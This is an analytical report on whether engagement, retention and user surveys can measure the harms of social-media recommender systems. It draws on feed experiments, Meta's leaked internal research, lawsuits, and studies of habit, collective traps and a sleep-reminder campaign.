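The larger study by Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. Its average estimate was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, so an average change of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. The method most similar to the toxicity filter moved toxic posts down, and it changed well-being by +0.003 SD, with a plausible range of about −0.05 to +0.06. If moving toxic posts down affects people the same way as hiding them, a worsening of 0.15 SD would be very hard to explain.

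However, the studies used different treatments and questionnaires. The filter removed nearly every toxic post and comment, while the ranking method only reordered the first few dozen items, so people who kept scrolling could still find the toxic ones. The WHO-5 covers good feelings, while the GAD-7 and PHQ-8 cover symptoms such as worry, poor sleep and hopelessness. Three of the researchers worked on both studies, which used related software, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups with incompatible methods.

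Sample size is the main reason for caution. The toxicity trial's standard error was 0.05 SD, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. If it were 0.05 SD, a trial of this size would have about a 17% chance of a statistically significant result, and any such result would have to be at least 0.10 SD, double the true effect. Significant results from small trials therefore tend to overstate the effect. A replication with the same design would need about 5,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD.

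Attrition adds some uncertainty. Of 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 completed the second survey and recorded activity with the extension. The filter didn't measurably affect who dropped out, but the people who remained may have reacted differently from those who left.

Other features of the trial make its result more credible. The researchers named the symptom scales as their main outcome in advance, the two waves gave similar results, and the estimate was still 0.13 SD after twelve weeks, though less precise. Most participants probably had little reason to expect the filter to make them feel worse, and those with filtered feeds were no more likely than others to say their experience had changed. It is reasonable to believe that the filter didn't improve people's mental health and probably worsened it a little. The figure of 0.15 SD is less certain, and it shouldn't guide policy on its own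 until another team repeats the trial.

### What a change in engagement can reveal

The Facebook experiment counts against reading higher engagement as a sign that people are better off, because people felt slightly better after giving the service up. The comparison of five ranking methods doesn't support that reading either, since time on X rose substantially under some methods and fell substantially under others, with no detectable change in well-being.

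There is also experimental evidence against the opposite rule, which many critics of engagement-based ranking would prefer, that a less engaging feed is a healthier one. Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in the first trial and increased symptoms in the second. If the second result fails to replicate, the case against this rule will be weaker, but some evidence will remain. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes both reduced time on Facebook and made people's reported experiences worse, although both also seemed to raise time on X.

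Taken together, the two toxicity trials suggest, but don't establish, that a fall in engagement can be a bad sign. Time on Facebook fell in one and symptoms rose in the other, but no single experiment measured both. The first trial also hid more content, included YouTube instead of Reddit and took place two years earlier. The 9% fall also doesn't show whether users lost something they valued or escaped something they couldn't ignore. The survey of 4,120 people suggests that some of the lost clicks were on posts that people found unpleasant to read.

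Apart from the toxicity trial, every average effect on lasting mood or well-being was 0.06 SD or less, and no measure should be expected to track changes so close to zero. This is a fair defence of engagement metrics on well-being, and the small effects also count against confident claims that ranking is ruining people's mental health. The defence is weaker for the other outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's anger and their feelings about political opponents within a week, by amounts they could detect in a few hundred people, and engagement did not reliably reflect these changes.

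All of the experiments that altered feeds used browser extensions on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues could change only the feeds that their participants saw during the 8.5 minutes a day they spent on the three services in a desktop browser. They may have seen their ordinary feeds on a phone for much longer, so the null result on well-being is weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform changed its ranking everywhere. The experiments also studied adults in the United States, often during an election campaign, so they provide little evidence about teenagers.

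These estimates are all averages, which can hide harm to a minority just as average engagement can. Stray and colleagues would also have found no average change if a tenth of their participants had become 0.27 SD worse and the rest 0.03 SD better. They compared people by party, race and gender and found no significant differences in well-being, but none of those categories identifies people who were already struggling. In the toxicity trial, the estimated rise in symptoms was 0.05 SD for the quarter of participants with the fewest symptoms at the start and 0.22 SD for the quarter with the most. The trial had 664 participants, too few to tell whether that difference was real.

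## What did the platforms' own records show?

Outside researchers can alter only the feeds of people who agree to install their software, but a platform can change its ranking for everybody and compare the effect on engagement with the results of its own surveys. Leaks, testimony and lawsuits have made some of these comparisons public, mostly from Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta (the company was called Facebook until October 2021).

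### A formula meant to reward conversation

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that get people talking to each other rather than just scrolling. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as better for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the service. The company was therefore trying to identify engagement that was good for people, not just to increase engagement.

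According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting on leaked documents, Facebook used a points system to judge its progress. A like earned one point, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Under those weights, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten likes and ten substantial, angry comments would earn 310.

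Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news posts, according to the same reporting. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had begun attacking opponents more because attacks now spread further. The parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tactics, but their account fits Clementson's argument that ranking changes what people post.

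In November 2018, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more, on average, with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The company's behavioural data therefore conflicted with users' own answers about the same posts. His statement concerns an average and doesn't establish how large the difference was.

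Staff found similar patterns the following year. In one internal analysis, they found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality on Facebook's own system. In another, they found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. These operators mainly copied posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

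In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. It had thus concluded that two of the actions it rewarded were a poor guide for at least one subject. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also said they ranked political and health content differently. Facebook's decision doesn't show that comments and shares were a poor guide for other subjects, or that removing them reduced harm.

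Correlations between engagement and quality in a company's own data can also be misleading. Suppose posts have unrelated scores from 1 to 10 for engagement and quality, and the feed shows only posts whose two scores add up to at least 12. A post with a quality score of 2 then needs an engagement score of 10 to appear, while a post with a quality score of 9 needs only 3. Among the posts users saw, low quality will go with high engagement, but only because of the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, but many of the workshop's participants still thought the negative relationship was real. Some had found it to be stronger for political and health posts.

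A 2020 internal Facebook study of comments found that content which drew engagement from people of different political views tended to be of much higher quality than content that appealed to one side. This suggests that behavioural data could also help identify good content if Facebook considered who engaged as well as how many people did.

### Good or bad for the world

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". A 2020 analysis compared the answers with how many people saw each post. Very widely seen posts, especially the top 1–2%, were rated "good" less often than average and "bad" more often.

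The question is vague, and some people might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world because the massacre itself was bad. Posts with very high reach are also shown to many people who don't follow the author, so their lower ratings may partly reflect a less sympathetic audience. Still, a team that judged posts by their reach would have counted these posts as successes.

The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had tested ranking those posts lower in the feed. People saw less of this content but opened Facebook less often, so the company tried and adopted a weaker version. An engagement metric therefore counted against a change that had achieved its stated aim. As in the trial where hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook, the drop in visits doesn't show whether users had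 lost something they valued.

### An experiment with hidden likes

In Project Daisy, a test of hiding the number of likes on posts, engagement and well-being also moved in opposite directions. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes extensive tests on Facebook and Instagram. Hiding likes reduced measures of revenue, advertising and engagement, but it also made likes less important to teenagers and had positive effects on their well-being.

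The company launched the feature on Instagram but dropped it on Facebook. The results for teenagers were similar on both services, but teenagers made up a much smaller share of Facebook's users. Favourable reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics also influenced the decision. When the feature reached Instagram in May 2021, users had to turn it on themselves. The benefits in the tests may therefore have reached few people, since teenagers who worry about likes may be the least willing to hide them.

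This evidence is more useful than a correlation because the company changed something and measured what followed. It also suggests the opposite of the toxicity trials, in which lower engagement seemed to go with worse symptoms.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Between 27 June and 8 July 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of its users about 22 kinds of problem, using what it called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Instagram's slides of the results (2024) became public as an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Published counts of the responses differ. *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, an article by the Japanese investigative newsroom Tansa, gives 270,000.

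Each person answered questions about five problems, chosen at random from the 22. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or never. Those who had experienced a problem in the past week then answered further questions about one of the problems, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it.

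Overall, 51.6% reported at least one problem in the past week. The figure was 54.1% among users aged 13 to 15, 57.3% among those aged 16 and 17, and 31.2% among those aged 45 or over.

The 51.6% is not the share of users who suffered harm, because the list included too many advertisements, an app that froze and a feeling that too few people saw one's posts, as well as sexual harassment and threats of self-harm. The total also depends on how many questions a company asks. Each person answered questions about at most five of the 22 problems. If the problems were unrelated, asking everyone about all 22 would have found at least one problem for about 96% of people. The real figure would be lower because the same people tend to have several problems. The rates for particular harms are therefore much more informative.

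Arturo Bejar, the former Meta engineering leader, had returned as a consultant to work on well-being at Instagram. On 5 October 2021 he emailed some of these rates to Zuckerberg, but several were too high. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) explains that the company's researchers had calculated the rates for each age group only among people who had reported some bad experience. Multiplying them by 54.1%, the share of 13-to-15-year-olds who had reported one, gives a rough correction.

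| Experience in the past seven days, ages 13–15 | Figure in the email | Approximate corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Was the target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 39.4% | 21% |

*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, gives the company's own revised figure for unwanted sexual advances, which is also 13%. The other two corrections agree with the slides, which give separate figures for girls and boys. Among 13-to-15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, while 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been the target of bullying. The error nearly doubled the reported rates, so anyone who quotes the email should use the corrected ones. Even after the correction, about one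 in eight young teenagers reported an unwanted sexual advance within one week.

Instagram also put some of the questions to a holdout group to find out whether recent changes by the teams working on users' well-being had helped. It chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People with the changes were less likely to have seen disturbing images or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The slides describe no other significant differences. Instagram asked the holdout group only about problems that its teams were working on, so the comparison can't show whether other problems changed.

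The survey also measured Instagram as a whole rather than its recommender system. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, and 93.8% said the sender was a stranger. Changing the feed might prevent few of these messages, unless the recommender had helped the strangers find the people they contacted.

Some of these experiences did affect behaviour that Instagram records. Blocking or muting an account was the most common response to a bad experience, followed by closing the app. Contact from a fake account deterred posting least, but it still discouraged 22.6% of those affected at least somewhat. Engagement data therefore partly reflect these harms. But people close an app for many reasons, and Instagram had to ask users to find out which closures followed harassment.

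### Why the published figures looked so different

Meta's public reports give a far less alarming picture than the survey. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) put bullying and harassment at 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram, and hate speech and violence and incitement at 2 per 10,000 each. These figures measure prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the company's rules.

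The two sets of figures can both be correct, partly because one counts views and the other counts people. Suppose 5.5 of every 10,000 views are of posts that contain bullying, and these views are spread evenly across users. Somebody who views 100 posts in a week has about a 5% chance of seeing bullying at least once, and somebody who views 1,000 has about a 42% chance. If the same people see most of the bullying, fewer users see it, but those users see it more often.

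The same arithmetic weakens a comparison in a lawsuit by 33 US states. Social Media Today reports that Meta had said hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, while in one of its internal surveys an average of 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The states argued that Meta was hiding the higher number. But at the published rate, a person who views just over 200 posts in a week would have a 19.3% chance of seeing hate speech. The two figures are therefore consistent, although this doesn't show that the published rate was accurate.

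The figures also differ because much of what upsets people breaks no rule. Bejar told Zuckerberg that his 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen." It distressed her, but Bejar judged it far from breaking Instagram's rules, so it would not count towards prevalence however many people saw it. By 2015, Facebook knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported didn't technically break its policies. In half the experiences teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders.

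Bullying also does the most harm to the person it targets. If 1,000 people see a cruel comment about one teenager, the teenager accounts for one of those 1,000 views. A company could lower the view count by showing the comment to fewer people, without helping the teenager.

User reports are no better as a count of harm. Bejar told Zuckerberg that 1% of people who had a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of reported cases. Out of a million users, about 510,000 (51%) would have a bad experience in a week, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would see the content removed. The 51% includes complaints about advertisements and crashes, so a low reporting rate is partly to be expected.

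The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. When Facebook first gave teenagers a set of questions about bullying, 11% of the 13- and 14-year-olds who started the questions finished them. After the company rewrote the questions with teenagers' help, 82% finished a longer version. A platform that treated few complaints as a sign of safety could appear safer by making its complaint form harder to complete.

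Bejar argues that Meta answers evidence of harm by talking about prevalence, and that problems it doesn't measure go unaddressed. He and a colleague said that managers who had built careers on reducing prevalence resisted the new approach. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), an article about Bejar's experience, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone calls it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between prevalence and user surveys, and says the company acts on both. The holdout comparison partly supports Stone, because it shows that Instagram used the survey to check its own work, but it doesn't address Bejar's complaint about what the company told the public.

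### What happened in court

A jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that in August 2026 a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users. The two sums total $942 million, compared with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that in October a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook's users about privacy and content moderation.

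A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Both companies appealed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

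Meta also reached a settlement with Massachusetts worth up to $516 million. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta That Requires Design Changes*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, lists changes including private accounts by default for teenagers and limits on messages from adults they haven't connected with. Meta must also disable like counts on teenagers' own posts, a change similar to one it tested in Project Daisy and then made optional.

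These outcomes are weak evidence about the effects of recommender systems. The New Mexico juries considered what Meta had told people. The Los Angeles jury considered harm to one person, and its verdict can't show how many other users suffered the same harm or how much of it came from ranking. Companies settle cases for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. The lawsuits are useful for measurement mainly because of the records they made public.

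In a 2021 Meta survey, 19% of young teenagers on Instagram reported seeing unwanted nude or sexual images, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). The article also quotes a March 2025 deposition in which Mosseri, Instagram's head, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Stone pointed out that the figure came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts. This is a real limitation for estimating how many images broke the rules, but it matters less for estimating how many teenagers saw something they hadn't wanted to see, since only they know what they wanted.

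Companies can also cite usage data in their defence. According to a Claims Journal headline, YouTube's lawyer saw no addiction in half an hour of videos. A short viewing time counts against a claim of addiction, but it doesn't show that the videos were harmless.

### How far selected documents can be trusted

Meta's main reply to the leaks is that outsiders have seen an unrepresentative selection. After the Wall Street Journal published internal research on teenagers in September 2021, Instagram's response, *Using research to improve your experience* (Newton, 2021), said that the story relied on a limited set of findings and cast them in a negative light. Facebook's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) adds that the company's staff deliberately highlight the worst results in their slides to find out what needs improving. If so, the documents were already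 selective before anyone leaked them, and lawyers then had a strong reason to choose the most damaging ones.

This objection is a strong reason not to use the leaks to estimate how often engagement and welfare conflict. A company that ran 1,000 tests and found ten conflicts could look terrible if outsiders saw only those ten. But the objection is a much weaker defence of engagement as proof of safety, because a few sound counterexamples are enough to show that engagement can rise or fall without users' welfare moving the same way. Project Daisy is probably the best counterexample, since its evidence comes from tests rather than a correlation.

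Most of the records also describe old systems, which Facebook and Instagram ran between 2018 and 2021. Both services have since changed their ranking and their protections for teenagers. The 2018 weights can't show how either feed ranks posts today, and the survey can't show how many teenagers now receive unwanted advances.

Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its other test results and later rounds of its surveys. Mosseri said in the same deposition that the company generally does not share survey results.

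## Does it help to measure whether users keep coming back?

Clicks, comments and viewing time can all mislead over a week or two. Defenders of behavioural data can accept this and argue that companies should measure retention over a longer period. People may click on things they regret, they argue, but they eventually abandon a service that makes their lives worse, so retention should follow their welfare. Retention also falls when people leave, whereas their departure can raise average engagement.

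This argument has some theoretical support. In the two-systems model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a visit is better evidence of value than the length of a session. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a model in which users visit more often when the value they get from recommendations is above a threshold, and less often when it is below. If it stays below the threshold, visits fall to zero. Heavy use also reduces interest, so a platform can't increase visits indefinitely.

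### What happened when companies waited

Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which an early result conflicted with a later one. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos to maximise clicks and began using a combination of clicks and watch time. It also lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Facebook tested roughly the reverse on a random group of users by removing from its ranking formula some of the terms that favour high-quality content.

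| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube: "trashy" videos ranked lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months, then exceeded the holdout group's |
| Facebook: fewer quality terms | Impressions (views of posts) up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

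A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have given the wrong answer in each case. These cases are good evidence that long-run use is a better guide than short-run use, but weaker evidence that long-run use tracks welfare, because every result in the table measures use.

The kind of content also matters. In Facebook's test, the biggest impact came from turning off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Clickbait disappoints most people who click on it, so they have good reason to gradually stop using a feed full of it. But someone with an eating disorder who wants dieting videos may keep coming back for them.

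Users can also be harmed while a platform waits for retention data. Facebook's result changed direction at some point between one month and two years, and the test group had the worse feed all that time. If retention takes a year to fall, the drop can confirm that a change was bad, but too late to prevent the harm.

Engagement-based ranking itself also does well on long-run use. Several platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and these users came back less and spent less time on the service. On Twitter, people in a chronological group that began in 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Yet in the audit by Milli and colleagues, users wanted the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. People decide whether to return to a service as a whole, so retention doesn't measure which parts of it harm them.

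A company that relies on retention as a measure still has to rank posts using signals it can measure sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a longer comment, were the most valuable for retention. But Facebook's 2018 formula also favoured such comments, and its own researchers warned about the effects on political posts. The things that keep people coming back may therefore also make a feed more hostile.

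### Inferring value from the timing of visits

People can also return to an app on impulse. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), by four researchers at Meta, proposes a method for separating impulsive visits from valued ones. The method estimates a user's tastes from when they come back and what they saw on earlier visits, ignoring likes and watch time.

In their model, each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. The rate of visits at time t is:

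λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

The sum covers every earlier visit, and s is the time of that visit. The other symbols are:

- μ is the rate at which the user would visit whatever had happened before.
- α₁ is the average number of extra visits that a session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through value. They depend on how well the session matched the user's impulsive tastes and their considered ones.
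- β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly these two effects fade. The model assumes that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in the paper's simulations, and time is measured in days. One session is mostly moreish (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) and another is mostly valuable (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4).

| Extra visits | Mostly moreish session | Mostly valuable session |
|---|---|---|
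| Daily rate immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Daily rate one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Daily rate two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total directly triggered | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sessions trigger the same number of extra visits, but at different times, so a simple count of returning users would score them equally. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the two effects fade at different rates, only one set of values can produce a given pattern of visit rates. With enough data, a platform could therefore estimate which content produces the quick returns and which produces the lasting ones, then rank items by the lasting effect alone.

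The proof also requires that the user has seen a wide enough variety of content, and that what they see does not depend on when they visited before. A feed that learns from every visit would break the second condition.

A more serious difficulty is that the method separates a fast effect from a slow one mathematically, but it only assumes that the slow one represents value. If returning becomes a habit that lasts for weeks, the method will count the habit as value and recommend more of whatever created it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. In their simulations, estimates of the user's tastes were very poor when the two effects faded at the same rate.

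The researchers tested the method only on data they had generated from the model. On this data, it achieved the highest possible value for the user. Ranking by impulse and value together achieved almost half as much once the two conflicted even slightly. One of the tests used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions from a single simulated user. A real person visiting ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data, although a platform could pool data from people with similar tastes.

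Agarwal and colleagues expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right, and they cite evidence that value and long-term retention are correlated. They warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do this by making sessions so tempting that people return on impulse. Their paper therefore supports analysing return visits carefully rather than just counting them, as is usually done.

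### When returning is a habit

An experiment in 2020, described in *Digital Addiction* (2021), suggests that habits last for weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

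The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The paid group still used these apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Both groups had access to the same apps, so a difference in what the companies offered can't easily explain the gap. The people who had been paid had partly lost the habit or found other things to do.

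This is a problem for the method that Agarwal and colleagues propose, because an effect that takes weeks to fade would look like value. It is also a problem for simpler uses of retention. If people use a service today partly because they used it last month, a company can increase future use by any means that gets people started.

Habits aren't necessarily bad. The three economists' 2026 policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, points out that a habit could reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. For example, someone who has spent months finding good woodworking channels has more reason to return than a newcomer does. Habits do more damage when people also have trouble stopping, because each lapse makes later ones more likely.

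To measure that trouble, the researchers gave some participants, again at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override them immediately. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which would make little sense if all their time on these apps reflected what they wanted.

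Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A retention metric that counts daily users would count a person from either group as one active user.

The experiment doesn't show that these people would be better off without social media. The policy brief estimates that overuse costs about $20 billion a year across the United States, while other estimates suggest that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users. The payments improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Someone who keeps returning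 may gain a lot overall and still wish they spent an hour less on the service each day.

The 31% estimate calls for some caution. The participants were volunteers, although adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Short-form video has grown greatly since 2020, so the figure may not describe current feeds.

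### When people stay because everyone else does

Researchers usually estimate what a platform is worth to its users by asking how much money one person would want before leaving, while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked this question in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, then asked it again after changing what everyone else would do.

The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a procedure with real money that gave students a reason to answer honestly. They then asked how much students would want if all the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave in return for payment. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all the participants at their university, including themselves, leave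 together. They told students this would happen if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| To leave after the others have also received an offer to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| For all participants to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

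The averages for TikTok show how users can keep coming back to a service that makes them worse off. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok counts as $0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. Being the only one to leave would cost that user another $55, for a total of −$79, so the user stays.

Retention reflects the $55 gap between using the service and being left out of it, but not the −$24. A company could therefore raise retention by improving its service or by making life harder for people who don't use it. When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out. A perfectly rational user with perfect self-control would also stay, so this result doesn't require impulse or habit.

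The same gap makes retention insensitive to changes in ranking. Suppose a new ranking system makes the service worth $30 a month less to every user. A user who would want $55 to quit while others stayed loses $30 and stays, while one who would want $10 leaves. The company would see some users leave, but they would be those with the weakest reasons to stay, and most of the loss would fall on people who were still active.

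To check whether their procedure produces negative values for any popular app, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated it for navigation and maps apps. People valued these less when everyone would lose them, but the average value remained large and positive. Another possible objection is that students didn't believe the mass departure would happen. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance of it happening at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative answers.

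The sample is a bigger limitation. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually eager to have these platforms removed. More than half of the Instagram users would not have paid to remove it. The questions were also about losing a platform altogether, so the study can't show how much of the trap comes from ranking.

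Users' answers also leave out people who never joined. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that the average amount students would pay to remove TikTok from campus rises from $24 to $43 when the calculation includes non-users. Even a perfect measure of returning users' welfare would leave out non-users and anyone the returning users harm.

### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

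A recommender system can also make people use a platform more by learning more about them, even during a campaign meant to reduce use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines such a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

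The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos. The bonus stopped once a reminder appeared in their feed, so the campaign boosted at most one video per person. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group.

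| | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for all eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable difference |

A typical user of the platform watches for about 1.8 hours a day, so a 2.18% rise is a little over two minutes. But only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, as did 2.3% of the control group. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that total use rose by 13.5%, or about 15 minutes a day, and that late-night use nearly doubled.

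Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign accidentally retrained the recommender system. Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus then put a celebrity in their feeds, and their response provided new data. After the system next updated its estimates of their preferences, it began recommending more videos of related kinds, and these people watched more. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

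Several results fit this explanation. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5% larger, while books' share was 2.4% smaller and current affairs' was 1.3% smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained more. People also watched a larger proportion of what the system recommended. The campaign's change to the ranking did not cover live streams, and viewing of them stayed the same.

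The rise in use is much more certain than its cause. The evidence for retraining is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from people's feeds and viewing. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, much less than the share of games. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so some of the shift may reflect what people watch late at night. Luo and colleagues predicted the largest effects among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content before. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. They also can't rule out that a kind word from a celebrity made people fonder of the platform.

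Under the retention defence, this looks like a success. People used the service more for weeks and watched more of what it offered, which suggests that the recommendations suited them better. But the platform based the campaign on the opposite view, publicly acknowledging that too much late-night use can deprive people of sleep and eventually drive them away. If that is right, eight weeks may be too short to see people leave, given how long Facebook's result took to reverse.

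Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep, mood or satisfaction, so their data can't show whether the campaign harmed anyone. Someone coming home from a night shift may have enjoyed an extra 15 minutes of videos, while a student with an exam in the morning may have regretted them. The platform's records would look the same for both. Luo and colleagues suggest that future experiments combine usage data with surveys or measures of well-being.

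## Can surveys of users measure harm?

Surveys can record regret, distress and unwanted contact that usage data don't clearly show. For example, if a night-shift worker and a student both watch for an extra 15 minutes, asking whether they were glad they had stayed up would distinguish the one who was from the one who wasn't. But few people answer surveys, the wording affects the results, and people can't report harms they haven't noticed.

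### Questions about items and questions about people

Surveys can detect different harms depending on whether they are item-level, with questions such as "Was this video worth your time?", or user-level, covering a person's recent experience or general state. Instagram's survey of bad experiences and Meta's TRIPS were both user-level. TRIPS tracked the share of Facebook and Instagram users who said they had encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or impersonation in the past seven days.

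| Harm | Item-level survey | User-level survey |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbing video | Can detect it at once | Can detect it if the user remembers |
| Threatening messages from a stranger | Misses them, because they aren't recommended items | Can detect them |
| Lost sleep, or feeling worse after many similar videos | Mostly misses it | Can detect it, but not identify the cause |
| A false belief that the user accepts | Misses it | Misses it without a test of knowledge |
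| Harm to somebody who doesn't use the service | Misses it | Misses it |

User-level surveys can cover what happens offline. The dating app Hinge, for example, asks people how their dates went, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute holds up as a model. But someone who reports feeling worse about their body this week may have seen 2,000 posts, and their answer doesn't show which ones contributed. Item-level surveys ask about a specific post, but a person could rate each of fifty dieting videos as worth their time and still be worse off after watching them all.

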